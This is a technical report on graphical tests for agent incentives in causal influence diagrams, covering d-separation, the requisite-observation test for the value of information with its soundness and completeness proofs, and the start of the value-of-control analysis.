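# Graphical tests for agent incentives in causal influence diagrams: soundness, completeness and what an auditor may conclude

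## Decision diagrams, models and what a sound or complete test is

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. Its nodes stand for an agent's decision, the features of the environment that bear on the decision, and the utility that the agent maximises. Its arrows stand for causal influence. Decision analysts have drawn influence diagrams since the 1970s to help people choose well. AI safety researchers instead take the objective and the environment as given, and use the diagrams to work out what a system that optimises the objective would have reason to find out, react to or change. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) covers four such incentives and gives a test for each that uses only the graph.

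Graphical tests are useful because people often know what influences what long before they know by how much. The designer of a content recommender may be sure that the posts on the screen affect a user's opinions, and that the opinions affect the clicks, without having a formula for either effect. But one diagram fits many different decision problems, so a test result is a statement about all of those problems or about at least one of them. Most of the definitions below distinguish these two readings.

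### A diagram with three nodes

Suppose that someone tosses a fair coin, a player sees how it landed and calls heads or tails, and a payoff follows. Call the coin $X$, the call $D$ (for decision) and the payoff $U$ (for utility). The diagram has three arrows:

- $X \to D$: the player sees the coin before calling.
- $X \to U$: the coin may affect the payoff directly.
- $D \to U$: the call may affect the payoff.

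An arrow into a decision marks information that the agent has when it decides, so it is called an information link, and the variable at its tail is called an observation. The arrow does not force the agent to do anything. There is no arrow from $D$ to $X$, so the call cannot influence the toss.

A causal influence diagram is a directed acyclic graph, meaning that following its arrows never leads back to the starting node. Its nodes are decisions, utilities, and the remaining variables of the environment. Utility nodes have no outgoing arrows. A node's parents are the nodes with an arrow into it, and its descendants are the nodes reachable from it by following arrows forward. Until the discussion of agents that decide more than once, all diagrams here have a single decision. Everitt and colleagues count supervised learning among the single-decision cases, along with the choice of a whole policy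 for a task with many steps, if that choice is treated as the decision.

In a causal influence diagram, as defined in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019), every arrow must be causal. The older literature on influence diagrams required this only downstream of a decision and allowed arrows elsewhere to record mere correlation. The value of information does not need the stricter requirement, but most of the other incentive concepts do, because they involve hypothetical changes to variables upstream of the decision.

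### Models, policies and interventions

The diagram for the coin game does not fix what the payoff is. To get a definite decision problem one has to add functions and probabilities, and the result is a structural causal influence model. Formally it is a tuple $\langle \mathcal{G}, \mathcal{E}, F, P \rangle$, where

- $\mathcal{G}$ is the diagram, with a finite set of possible values for each variable (real numbers, in the case of utilities);
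- $\mathcal{E}$ contains one noise variable $\mathcal{E}^V$ for each variable $V$, standing for whatever the diagram leaves out;
- $F$ contains a function $f^V$ for every variable except the decision, which computes the value of $V$ from the parents of $V$ and from $\mathcal{E}^V$;
- $P$ is a probability distribution over the noise variables, which are independent of one another.

All the randomness in the model comes from the noise, so a noise value $\varepsilon$ and the agent's decision rule together determine the value of every variable.

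The model leaves the decision's function for the agent to choose. This function, called a policy $\pi$, takes the observations and a noise variable, which lets the agent randomise, and returns a decision. A policy is optimal if no other policy gives a higher expected utility $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathcal{U}]$, where $\mathcal{U}$ is the sum of all the utility nodes. In the version of the coin game where the player gets 1 for a call that matches the coin and 0 otherwise, the policy "call what you see" always yields 1 and is the only optimal policy, while "always call heads" yields 1/2 on average.

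A table of probabilities is enough to compute expected utility, but the model uses functions and noise so that it can also answer counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened in this very case had something been different. Carey (2024), in the Oxford doctoral thesis *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, explains the difference with a sprinkler and a lawn, and the version here uses round numbers. In one model, nine lawns in ten are healthy exactly when the sprinkler is on, and the tenth is healthy exactly when it is off. In another model, eight lawns in ten are healthy exactly when the sprinkler is on, one is always healthy, and one never is. Both models predict a healthy lawn 90% of the time with the sprinkler on and 10% of the time with it off, so no experiment that switches sprinklers on and off can tell them apart. But they disagree about whether a lawn that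 is healthy with the sprinkler on would also have been healthy with it off. In the first model it certainly would not have been. In the second the chance is 1/9, because one in nine of the lawns that are healthy with the sprinkler on is always healthy. Two of the four incentives depend on comparisons like this one, which hold the noise fixed and vary something else, and a probability table does not contain the information needed to make them.

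The intervention $\text{do}(X=x)$ replaces the function that normally determines $X$ with the constant $x$ and leaves every other function unchanged. We write $D_x(\varepsilon)$ for the decision that the agent would take under noise $\varepsilon$ if $X$ were set to $x$. In the coin game, $\text{do}(X=\text{heads})$ means placing the coin heads up. A player who calls what she sees will then call heads, while one who always calls tails will still call tails.

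A soft intervention replaces the function for $X$ with a new function $g^X$ that has the same inputs, the parents of $X$ and its noise. The new function can be constant, so $\text{do}(X=x)$ is a special case. The difference from a hard intervention shows when $X$ has parents. Everitt and colleagues (2019) use the example of a machine learning system that recommends a daily calorie intake based on a fitness tracker's step count, which depends on how active the user is. A hard intervention sets the count to 10,000 however active the user is. A soft intervention could instead make the tracker more accurate, so that the count still depends on activity but with less error. It could not make the count depend on the weather, because the diagram has no arrow from the weather to the count.

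### What it takes for a model to fit a diagram

A model is compatible with a diagram if each variable depends on nothing except its parents in the diagram and its own noise. The definition puts a limit on what a function may use and does not require it to use everything it is given. Consider three payoff rules for the coin game:

- Matching: the player earns 1 if the call equals the coin.
- Heads pays: the player earns 1 for calling heads, however the coin fell.
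- Luck: the player earns 1 if the coin fell heads, whatever the call.

All three models are compatible with the same three-arrow diagram, although $U$ does not depend directly on $X$ in the second or on $D$ in the third. An arrow means that a direct influence may exist. Omitting an arrow is a stronger claim, because it rules out that influence in every model compatible with the diagram.

Carey's thesis uses a slightly different convention, in which an arrow enters an environment or utility variable only from variables that its function actually depends on, so the second and third games would belong to smaller diagrams. This makes the class of models for a given diagram narrower than in the 2021 paper. Anything that holds in every model of the wider class also holds in every model of the narrower one, but a proof that the wider class contains a model with a given property does not by itself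 show that the narrower class contains one. This report uses the 2021 definition from here on.

### d-separation

Some of the tests depend on whether one variable can carry information about another, given what the agent already knows. A rule called d-separation (the "d" is for "directional") determines this from the paths in the graph. A path is any sequence of nodes joined by arrows, whichever way the arrows point, though their directions affect whether information gets through. Each inner node of a path forms one of three shapes with its two neighbours on the path.

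The first is the chain, $A \to B \to C$. In the fitness example, activity determines the step count, and an estimate of walking distance is computed from the step count alone. If we do not know the step count, we can learn about activity from the estimate. Once we know the count, the estimate adds nothing, so observing the middle of a chain blocks the path. Observing the middle of a fork, $A \leftarrow B \to C$, also blocks the path. Activity raises both the step count and the user's fitness, so we can learn about fitness from the count, but once we know the activity, this path carries no further information.

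The collider, $A \to B \leftarrow C$, behaves the opposite way. Toss two fair coins independently and wire up a lamp that lights exactly when they match. Without a view of the lamp, learning that the first coin shows heads leaves the probability of heads on the second at 1/2. If the lamp is on, the same news raises that probability from 1/2 to 1. The coins have not influenced one another. They have a common effect, and knowledge of the effect ties together what we can infer about the causes. A descendant of the collider has the same effect in weaker form. If we cannot see the lamp but have a report on it that is right nine times in ten, then a report of "on" together with heads on the first coin gives a probability of

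$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.9$$

for heads on the second. Geiger and Pearl (2013), in *On the Logic of Causal Models*, have a more everyday case: rain and a broken pipe are independent, but on a wet pavement evidence for one of them lowers our belief in the other, and it is enough to hear that somebody slipped.

A set of observed variables $Z$ blocks a path if the path contains a chain or a fork whose middle node is in $Z$, or a collider such that neither the middle node nor any of its descendants is in $Z$. If $Z$ blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them; otherwise they are d-connected given $Z$. In the three-node diagram, observing $D$ blocks the chain $X \to D \to U$, but the direct arrow $X \to U$ has no inner node, so nothing can block it. If that arrow were removed, $D$ would d-separate the coin $X$ from the payoff $U$.

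The rule is quick to apply to a large diagram. *d-Separation* (Geiger, Verma and Pearl, 2013) gives an algorithm that finds every node d-separated from a given set of nodes in time proportional to the number of arrows. The paper dates from the late 1980s and went online in 2013.

### Sound tests, complete tests and possible incentives

The same paper states what d-separation guarantees, and the incentive tests follow the pattern of its theorem. For a graph $G$, the set $Z$ d-separates $A$ from $B$ if and only if $A$ and $B$ are independent given $Z$ in every probability distribution that fits $G$. Soundness means that if $Z$ d-separates $A$ from $B$, they are independent given $Z$ in all of these distributions. Completeness means that if $Z$ does not d-separate them, they are dependent given $Z$ in at least one. *Causal Networks* (2013), another paper of the 1980s, proved soundness but could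 not rule out that a better graphical rule would find further independences. Geiger and Pearl ruled this out by constructing, for each independence that d-separation fails to find, a distribution that fits the graph and violates that independence.

The same idea applies to incentives, with "free of a given incentive" in place of "independent". A graphical test takes a diagram $\mathcal{G}$ and a variable $X$ and returns either "impossible" or "possible".

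- The test is **sound** if, whenever it returns "impossible", the incentive on $X$ is absent from every model compatible with $\mathcal{G}$.
- The test is **complete** if it returns "impossible" whenever the incentive is absent from every compatible model. Equivalently, whenever it returns "possible", at least one compatible model has the incentive on $X$.

Neither property is enough on its own. A test that always returns "possible" is sound because it never wrongly returns "impossible", and a test that always returns "impossible" is complete because it never wrongly returns "possible". No test that uses only the graph can do better than one that is both sound and complete.

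A **possible incentive** on $X$ in a diagram is an incentive that is present in at least one compatible model. A model with the incentive is a witness model, and completeness proofs usually construct one. The terms vary between papers. Everitt and colleagues (2019) describe a graph as "compatible with" an incentive. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) does too, but it also uses "compatible" for the relation between models and graphs. In the 2021 paper, a diagram "admits" an incentive instead.

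The three coin games show both kinds of result. Seeing the coin is worth 1/2 to the player under the matching rule and nothing under the other two, so the value of information on $X$ is a possible incentive in this diagram, with the matching game as its witness. Being able to set the coin is worth 1/2 under the luck rule and nothing under the other two, where the player already earns 1 for certain, so the value of control is also a possible incentive, with the luck game as its witness. The player cannot use the call to influence the coin in any compatible model, because the diagram has no arrow leading to the coin. An incentive to do so is therefore impossible, whatever the payoff rule.

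Two of the four incentives are present in a model only if a condition holds under all of its optimal policies. In the luck game, every policy is optimal, including the one that copies the coin, but the player has no incentive to respond to the coin because always calling tails does equally well. A possible response incentive therefore means that there is a compatible model in which every optimal policy responds to the variable. Replacing "a compatible model" with "every compatible model", or "every optimal policy" with "some optimal policy", would change the claim.

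### The four incentives

Everitt, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, illustrate the four incentives with the example of Mr Jones, who decides in the morning whether to run his sprinkler. He has seen the weather forecast and whether the newspaper has come, and he cares about how green the grass is. The last column of the table gives their answers, assuming that the forecast is informative and that water affects the lawn.

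| Incentive | Question | Where Mr Jones has it |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | Could the agent do better if it observed this variable before deciding? | The forecast and the weather, but not the newspaper |
| Value of control | Could the agent do better if it could also choose how this variable is determined? | The weather, the forecast (he could make it more accurate) and the grass |
| Response incentive | Under every optimal policy, would some change to this variable change the decision? | The forecast and, through it, the weather |
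| Instrumental control incentive | Under every optimal policy, does the decision affect expected utility through this variable? | The grass, but not the weather, which his sprinkler cannot change |

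## 1966–2021: testing whether an observation is worth having

Ronald Howard defined the value of information in 1966 by comparing two versions of a decision problem. In the first, the agent decides with what it already knows. In the second, a clairvoyant tells it, for free, the value of one more variable before it decides. The value of information on that variable is the increase in the agent's best attainable expected utility from the first version to the second. Decision analysts use this figure to judge whether a survey or laboratory test is worth its price. *Efficient Value of Information Computation* (2013) notes that the figure only approximates what a buyer should pay, because paying leaves the buyer with less money when making the decision. This does not matter here, because the agent pays nothing for its observations.

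For causal influence diagrams it is convenient to start with a variable that the agent already observes and ask what the agent would lose without it. Let

$$\mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M}) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathcal{U}]$$

be the best attainable expected utility in a model $\mathcal{M}$, and let $\mathcal{M}_{X \not\to D}$ be the same model without the arrow from $X$ to the decision. Everitt and colleagues, who take the definition from Shachter's work of 2016, call the observation $X$ **material** if

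$$\mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M}_{X \not\to D}) < \mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M}).$$

If the agent does not yet observe $X$, we add the arrow $X \to D$ and ask whether $X$ is material in the enlarged model $\mathcal{M}_{X \to D}$. If it is, $X$ has positive value of information. Adding the arrow requires no other change to the model, because the decision has no function until the agent picks a policy.

The variable must not be a descendant of the decision. Mr Jones would like to know how green the grass will be before he decides whether to run the sprinkler, but the sprinkler affects the grass, so an arrow from the grass to the decision would create a cycle. The definition therefore leaves the value of information undefined for descendants of the decision.

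The value of information is never negative, because an agent that gains an observation can ignore it. But the value depends on what else the agent observes, and a graphical test has to account for this. The forecast is valuable to Mr Jones when it is his only observation. If he could also see the coming weather itself, and the forecast depended only on the weather, the forecast would be worth nothing. Conversely, a variable that is worthless by itself can become valuable once the agent observes another one.

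### The requisite-observation test

Everitt and colleagues trace the test to Fagiuoli and Zaffalon (1998), Lauritzen and Nilsson (2001) and Shachter (2016). Write $\mathbf{Pa}^D$ for the parents of the decision, that is, everything the agent observes, and $\mathbf{U}^D$ for the utility nodes that are descendants of the decision. To test an observation $X$, take the decision together with all the other observations as the conditioning set:

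$$Z_X = \{D\} \cup (\mathbf{Pa}^D \setminus \{X\}).$$

$X$ is **nonrequisite** if $Z_X$ blocks every path between $X$ and the utilities in $\mathbf{U}^D$, and **requisite** otherwise. If the agent does not observe $X$, we add the arrow $X \to D$ before applying this condition. This section works towards the theorem that a single-decision diagram admits positive value of information for $X$ if and only if $X$ is requisite in the diagram with $X \to D$.

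The condition considers only utilities downstream of the decision, which excludes information that bears only on utilities the decision cannot affect. Suppose that Mr Jones also cares whether his football team won last night, and the newspaper carries the score. He can then learn something about his total utility from the newspaper, but nothing he does with the sprinkler changes the part that depends on the match.

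The conditioning set includes the decision $D$ because of the path $X \to D \to U$. If we left $D$ out, this path would be open for every observation $X$, and the agent's own reaction to $X$ would count as a reason to observe $X$. The set also includes the other observations because we are testing what $X$ adds to them. Conditioning on them blocks chains and forks, which excludes redundant information, and opens colliders, which captures information that is useful only in combination.

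The conditioning set must exclude $X$. Everitt and colleagues also count a path as blocked when one of its endpoints is in that set, so including $X$ would make every observation trivially nonrequisite.

*Bayes-Ball* (Shachter, 2013), a 1998 conference paper that went online in 2013, illustrates the conditioning with a decision maker who must choose an action whose benefit depends on an unknown state of the world. He observes three things: some history, which depends on the state; the design of an experiment; and the experiment's result, which depends on the state and the design. All three are requisite for the choice of action. The design is requisite even though it has no influence on the state and by itself reveals nothing about it, because the result is a collider, design → result ← state, and he needs to know how the experiment worked to interpret its result. If he could also observe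 the state directly, it would be the only requisite observation, because it blocks every path from the other three to the benefit.

Shachter's algorithm sends an imaginary ball through the diagram, ignoring the arrows into the decision, and counts every observation the ball visits as requisite. The ball starts at the utilities downstream of the decision. When it reaches an unobserved variable from a child, it moves on to all of that variable's parents and children; when it arrives from a parent, it moves on only to the children. An observed variable stops a ball that comes from a child and sends a ball that comes from a parent back to all the parents. These rules restate those for chains, forks and colliders.

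In the experiment example, the ball goes from the benefit to the state, from there to the history and the result, and from the result back up to the design. If the state is observed, the ball stops there. Whether the ball reaches a variable does not depend on whether that variable is observed, which is how the algorithm leaves $X$ out of the conditioning set when testing $X$. The running time grows linearly with the size of the diagram.

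The algorithm can rule out more observations as not worth having if the analyst also specifies which variables are deterministic functions of their parents, which the graph alone does not show. An agent that observes all the parents of such a variable in effect observes the variable too.

### Why a nonrequisite observation is never worth anything

The soundness proof rests on the lemma that every model has an optimal policy that uses only the requisite observations. Everitt and colleagues prove this as their Lemma 25, along the lines of an earlier theorem by Lauritzen and Nilsson. For a given model, let $R$ be the set of requisite observations and $N$ the set of nonrequisite ones, with values $r$ and $n$.

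1. *Set aside the utilities that are not downstream of the decision.* Their expected value is the same under every policy, so a policy that is optimal for $\mathbf{U}^D$ is optimal overall.

2. *Show that $D$ and $R$ alone block every path between $N$ and $\mathbf{U}^D$.* The definition gives us less than this. It tells us that each single member of $N$ is cut off once we also condition on the other members. Suppose, then, that given only $D$ and $R$ some path from a utility to a member of $N$ were open. Follow it from the utility and stop at the first member of $N$ that it reaches, say $W$. No inner node of this stretch is in $N$, so adding the rest of $N$ to the conditioning set cannot block it. But then $W$ is d-connected to the utility given $D$ and all the other observations, which contradicts the assumption that $W$ is nonrequisite.

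3. *Conclude that $n$ makes no difference to what any decision is worth.* Let $\mathcal{U}^D_d$ be the sum of the downstream utilities when an intervention sets the decision to $d$. The intervention removes the arrows into $D$, and removing arrows cannot open a path, so by the soundness of d-separation
$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{U}^D_d \mid r, n] = \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{U}^D_d \mid r].$$

4. *Build the policy.* For each $r$, choose a decision $d$ that maximises the right-hand side. This rule looks only at $r$, and in every situation $(r, n)$ that can occur it does as well as any rule that looks at both. It is therefore optimal.

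Everitt and colleagues prove the last step slightly differently. They take any optimal policy and feed it a fixed value $\tilde n$ in place of the true $n$. They use the same $\tilde n$ for all $r$, which leaves a small gap in the proof. If $\tilde n$ never occurs together with some $r$, optimality does not constrain what the original policy does at $(r, \tilde n)$, so it may choose a bad action there. Choosing $\tilde n$ separately for each $r$, from the values that can occur with it, closes the gap, so the lemma still holds.

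Step 2 depends on the graph in a way that is easy to overlook. Suppose that two gauges show exactly how a coin fell, and a player who sees both earns 1 for calling the coin correctly. Neither gauge is material, because with either one removed the other still gives the answer. With both removed, the player's expected utility drops from 1 to 1/2. So in a given model one cannot simply delete every immaterial observation at once. For nonrequisite observations one can, and step 2 is the reason. (Both gauges are requisite: the path from each gauge through the hidden coin to the payoff is open, whatever the other gauge shows.)

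Lauritzen and Nilsson introduced the term **minimal reduction** for the diagram $\mathcal{G}^{\min}$ obtained from $\mathcal{G}$ by deleting the arrows into the decision from all nonrequisite observations. For Mr Jones, this removes only the arrow from the newspaper to the sprinkler decision. By the lemma, every model has an optimal policy that remains available when we replace its diagram with the minimal reduction. The tests for control and response will use the lemma in this form.

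Soundness follows in a few lines. Suppose that $X$ is nonrequisite after we add the arrow $X \to D$. The minimal reduction of the enlarged diagram then lacks this arrow. By the lemma, some policy that is optimal in $\mathcal{M}_{X \to D}$ does not use $X$, so the agent can follow the same policy in $\mathcal{M}_{X \not\to D}$ and earn just as much. Hence

$$\mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M}_{X \not\to D}) = \mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M}_{X \to D}),$$

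and the value of information on $X$ is zero. The argument used no property of the functions or probabilities beyond compatibility with the diagram, so it covers every compatible model.

### Why an open path is not enough

One might try to argue the other direction as follows. If $X$ is requisite, some path between $X$ and a downstream utility is open. By the completeness of d-separation, the utility then depends on $X$, given the decision and the other observations, in some compatible probability distribution. So $X$ carries information about the utility, and the agent should want it.

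The last step does not follow. Information about the utility is worth having only if it can change what the agent should do. Let $o$ stand for the values of the other observations and $Q(d, x, o)$ for the expected utility of decision $d$ when $X = x$. An agent that cannot see $X$ attains

$$\sum_o P(o) \, \max_d \sum_x P(x \mid o) \, Q(d, x, o),$$

while an agent that can see it attains

$$\sum_o P(o) \sum_x P(x \mid o) \, \max_d Q(d, x, o).$$

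The two expressions differ only in whether the agent picks $d$ before or after it learns $x$. The value of information is positive exactly when, for some $o$, no single decision is best for all values of $X$ that can occur with $o$.

Take the diagram with arrows $X \to D$, $X \to U$ and $D \to U$, let $X$ be a fair bit, and let the agent choose between a gamble ($D=1$) and a safe option ($D=0$). Here are three payoff rules for this diagram:

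| What $X$ changes | Gamble if $X=0$ | Gamble if $X=1$ | Safe option | Best without seeing $X$ | Best after seeing $X$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The spread of the payoff | 5 | 0 or 10, equally likely | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| The mean of the payoff | 6 | 10 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| The best decision | 6 | 10 | 8 | 8 | 9 |

In the first row the agent learns from $X$ whether the gamble is risky, but the gamble's mean is 5 in either case, so the agent should always take it. In the second row the agent learns from $X$ how good the gamble will be, but the gamble is better than the safe option for both values of $X$. The third row is the only one where the agent acts differently after seeing $X$. It takes the safe option when $X=0$ and the gamble when $X=1$, so observing $X$ is worth 1. The utility depends on $X$ in all three models, so this dependence alone does not show whether $X$ is worth observing.

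An earlier attempt at completeness failed at this point. In *Welldefined Decision Scenarios*, a 1999 conference paper, Nielsen and Jensen (2013) asked when several decisions need no fixed order in time, and how much of the past each decision must take into account. They call a variable $X$ "required" for a decision $D$ if, for some choice of probabilities and utilities, the optimal strategy for $D$ depends on the state of $X$. This defines a possible incentive, though they don't use that term. In the simplest case, their rule is that $X$ is required if it precedes $D$ and is d-connected, given everything known at $D$, to a utility that is relevant for $D$. They then state a theorem that this rule, together with a companion rule for effects through later decisions, finds all the required variables and no others. In the proof, they refer the reader to the examples for the claim that every variable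 found is required.

Everitt and colleagues find two faults in the rule, one of them in its conditioning set. That set contains everything known at $D$, including $X$ itself, and on a literal reading a variable is never d-connected to anything given itself. The rule would then miss variables that plainly matter, such as a student's high school in a system that predicts grades from it, and so be unsound as a test for the value of information. The obvious repair is to remove $X$ from the set, but then $D$ must be added, because Nielsen and Jensen's set does not contain it and the path $X \to D \to U$ would otherwise make every observation count as required.

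The other fault is in the reasoning, and this repair would not fix it. Nielsen and Jensen argue that $X$ is required because the distribution of the variables that feed into the utility depends on $X$. That distribution also depends on $X$ in the first two rows of the table, where $X$ is worthless. Nielsen and Jensen do work out some payoff tables in which the optimal strategy changes with the observation, and they say that suitable numbers can be found in general. But they give no method for finding them for an arbitrary open path, and the examples do not obviously extend to a path with several colliders.

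In their preprint, Everitt and colleagues (2019) credited Nielsen and Jensen, along with Koller and Milch (2003), with proving completeness, and wrote that other earlier work had mostly covered soundness. The 2021 paper instead describes its proof as the first correct one known to its authors. It explains what is wrong with Nielsen and Jensen's argument but does not discuss Koller and Milch.

### A witness for a path through a collider

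For every diagram in which $X$ is requisite, a completeness proof must construct a compatible model in which $X$ is material. This is hard when the open path runs through colliders, but a small example is enough to show the main idea.

Let $X$ and $Y$ be two independent fair bits. The agent sees only $C = X \oplus Y$, which is 0 if the bits are equal and 1 if they differ. It then chooses $D$, and the utility $U$ is 1 if $D = Y$ and 0 otherwise. The arrows are $X \to C$, $Y \to C$, $C \to D$, $Y \to U$ and $D \to U$.

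Would the agent gain from seeing $X$ as well? $X$ has no influence on the utility except through what the agent sees, and it is independent of $Y$, the bit that the agent is trying to guess. But the path $X \to C \leftarrow Y \to U$ has an observed collider at $C$ and an unobserved fork at $Y$, so it is open given $C$ and $D$, and $X$ is requisite. The numbers agree:

- *Seeing only $C$.* If $C = 0$, the bits are equal, and both could be 0 or both 1 with equal probability. If $C = 1$, then $(X, Y)$ is $(0, 1)$ or $(1, 0)$, again with equal probability. $Y$ remains a fair bit in either case, and no policy does better than 1/2.
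- *Seeing $C$ and $X$.* The agent can compute $Y = C \oplus X$, and the policy $D = C \oplus X$ always earns 1.

The value of information on $X$ is therefore 1/2. If the agent could not see $C$, the collider would be closed and $X$ would have no value in any compatible model. Neither $C$ nor $X$ alone is correlated with $Y$, so a designer who checks a system's inputs one at a time for correlation with the target would miss the pair.

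The same diagram fits models in which $X$ is worth less. If $X$ is 1 with probability 0.9, an agent that sees only $C$ can guess that $Y$ is the opposite of $C$ and be right nine times in ten. Seeing $X$ then adds only 0.1. If $X$ is certain to be 1, seeing it adds nothing.

### The general construction

Everitt and colleagues extend this idea to any open path. Their construction, in an appendix to the 2021 paper, uses the values $-1$ and $1$ instead of bits, so multiplication replaces $\oplus$. The product of two signs is $1$ if they are equal and $-1$ if they differ. They use the construction to prove a result about response incentives, where the variable of interest may lie upstream of the observation, and obtain the value of information as a special case. The construction below is for that special case, with $X$ as the observation.

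Since $X$ is requisite, there is a utility $U$ downstream of $D$ and a path between $X$ and $U$ that is open given $D$ and the other observations. Any such path has the form

$$X \dashleftarrow S^0 \dashrightarrow C^1 \dashleftarrow S^1 \dashrightarrow C^2 \dashleftarrow \cdots \dashrightarrow C^m \dashleftarrow S^m \dashrightarrow U,$$

where a dashed arrow stands for a directed path that may pass through further variables. The $S^i$ are sources, from which the arrows lead away on both sides, and the $C^i$ are the colliders. If the path leaves $X$ along an outgoing arrow, $X$ and $S^0$ are the same variable. There may be no colliders at all, in which case $m = 0$. Because the path is open, the agent observes none of the sources apart possibly from $X$ itself, and each collider $C^i$ either is an observation or has one among its descendants. Call that observation $O^i$.

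There is also a directed path from $D$ to $U$, since $U$ is downstream of the decision. It meets the path from $S^m$ at some node $Y$, which may be $U$ itself. We may assume that no two of the paths from colliders to observations cross, since rerouting the main path through a crossing would leave it with fewer colliders.

Now assign the functions:

- Each source $S^i$ is $1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, independently of the others.
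- Each collider compares the sources on its two sides: $C^i = S^{i-1} \cdot S^i$.
- At the meeting point the decision has to match the last source: $Y = S^m \cdot D$.
- Every other variable on the paths copies the variable before it, so that $X = S^0$, $O^i = C^i$ and $U = Y$.
- Every variable that is not on any of the paths is constantly 0.

The agent earns 1 if its decision equals $S^m$ and $-1$ if it picks the opposite sign. It cannot see $S^m$, but it sees $X$ and the comparisons $O^1, \dots, O^m$, and it can multiply them together:

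$$X \cdot O^1 \cdot O^2 \cdots O^m = S^0 \cdot (S^0 S^1) \cdot (S^1 S^2) \cdots (S^{m-1} S^m) = S^m.$$

Every source except the last occurs twice in the product, and the square of a sign is 1. The policy that sets $D$ to this product therefore always earns 1.

Without $X$, the agent sees only the comparisons. Flipping the signs of all the sources at once leaves every product $S^{i-1} S^i$ unchanged, so the agent sees the same thing, but it changes the sign of $S^m$. Since the two situations are equally likely, $S^m$ is as likely to be $1$ as $-1$ whatever the agent sees, and every policy has expected utility 0. The value of information on $X$ in this model is 1, so $X$ is material and the diagram admits positive value of information for it.

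Suppose there are two colliders and the sources are $(S^0, S^1, S^2) = (-1, 1, -1)$. The agent sees $O^1 = -1$ and $O^2 = -1$. It would see the same values if the sources were $(1, -1, 1)$, but the right decision would then be $1$ instead of $-1$. The agent can distinguish the two cases only by observing $X$, which is $-1$ in the first and $1$ in the second.

The construction reduces to the coin-matching game when $m = 0$ and to the two-bit example when $m = 1$, except that a wrong answer now earns $-1$ instead of 0, so the gain from seeing $X$ is 1 instead of 1/2.

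The construction switches off every arrow it does not need, which the definition of compatibility allows. Carey's stricter convention, under which a function has to depend on all its parents, would exclude such a model. The construction can meet this convention if each variable follows its function above with probability $1 - \delta$ and otherwise follows some function that depends on all its parents. When $\delta$ is small, the best attainable expected utilities with and without $X$ change only slightly, so the gap between them, which was 1, stays positive.

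### Two related theorems of 2020

Everitt and colleagues note that two other groups independently discovered the completeness result after the 2019 preprint appeared. The two groups' theorems are closely related to it, but neither, as stated, is the same result.

*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022; first published in 2020) studies a learner that copies an expert without seeing everything the expert sees. In the main example, a system learns to drive from drone footage of a motorway. The footage shows the positions and speeds of the cars but not the tail light of the car in front, which the human driver also reacts to. In a binary-variable model of this example, the driver always earns a reward of 1, while a learner that reproduces the driver's accelerations from the positions and speeds alone earns 1/2. The paper proves a graphical condition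 under which the learner can match the distribution of the expert's reward in every compatible model. If the condition fails, there is a model in which no policy of the learner matches that distribution.

Unlike the value of information, the theorem compares the learner with an expert who need not be optimal. But Everitt and colleagues could use, almost unchanged, the model that Zhang and colleagues construct for the negative half. In that model, the open path contains hidden fair bits, and each other variable on it is the parity of its parents. The expert always succeeds, and every policy of the learner succeeds half the time. Likewise, in the motorway model, a learner that could also see the tail light would earn 1, so the tail light's value of information is 1/2.

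Lee and Bareinboim (2020), in *Characterizing Optimal Mixed Policies*, ask which variables an agent should intervene on and which it should observe when intervening. Their first theorem gives a necessary and sufficient condition for a set of actions and observations to contain nothing redundant. For a single action, the condition on observations matches the requisite-observation test. They cite preprints by Everitt and colleagues and by Carey and colleagues that had already used this condition for one decision, so they did not discover the test separately.

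Their definition of redundancy is also weaker than materiality. An observation counts as non-redundant if, in some model, there is a policy, not necessarily an optimal one, whose expected reward changes when the agent stops using the observation but otherwise behaves the same on average. The second row of the table above meets this definition. An agent that gambles exactly when $X = 1$ earns 4 or 10, which averages 7. If it gambles just as often but ignores $X$, it averages 6. But the best policy is always to gamble, and $X$ is useless for that policy. Lee and Bareinboim recognise the difference and separately define non-redundancy under optimality, which compares the best attainable rewards, as materiality does. They prove conditions under which an observation is redundant in this second sense, but not that these conditions find every redundant observation. In *A Complete Criterion for Value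 of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022) later proved a complete criterion for soluble diagrams with several decisions.

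## 1986–2021: testing whether a variable is worth controlling

For the value of control, decision analysts replace Howard's clairvoyant with a wizard, who lets the agent choose how a variable is set. In *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control*, a book chapter first published in 2010, Shachter and Heckerman (2016) credit the idea to a 1990 paper by James Matheson. They define the value of control as the most the agent should pay for the wizard's help.

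Everitt and colleagues state the definition with soft interventions. Write $\mathrm{EU}(\pi, g^X)$ for the expected utility when the agent follows the policy $\pi$ and the function $g^X$ determines $X$. A variable $X$ other than the decision has positive value of control in a model if

$$\max_\pi \mathrm{EU}(\pi, f^X) < \max_{\pi,\, g^X} \mathrm{EU}(\pi, g^X).$$

On the left, $X$ keeps its usual function $f^X$ and the agent picks the best policy. On the right, the agent picks a policy and a new function $g^X$ together, so it can adapt its policy to the change. The right side is never smaller, because the agent can choose $g^X = f^X$.

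The value of control, unlike the value of information, is also defined for descendants of the decision, because its definition adds no arrow to the diagram. For example, we can ask how much Mr Jones would gain by setting the greenness of the grass directly.

The intervention changes the function for $X$ and nothing else. Shachter and Heckerman illustrate this condition with the story of the monkey's paw, in which a man wishes for wealth and gets it through the death of his son. The value of control on his wealth is what the money alone would be worth to him. The definition leaves out the side effects that real ways of influencing a variable often have.

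### From the ancestor condition to the minimal reduction

Control over $X$ has value only if $X$ can influence a utility, so $X$ must be a utility node or an ancestor of one. Everitt and colleagues trace both the concept of value of control and this condition to Shachter's *Evaluating Influence Diagrams* (1986), which presents an algorithm for finding the optimal policy in an influence diagram. They knew of no more specific graphical test before their own.

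The ancestor condition is a sound test because, if no directed path leads from $X$ to a utility, replacing the function for $X$ does not change any utility under any policy. But the test is not complete. In the Mr Jones example, the path newspaper → sprinkler → grass makes the newspaper an ancestor of a utility, so the condition returns "possible".

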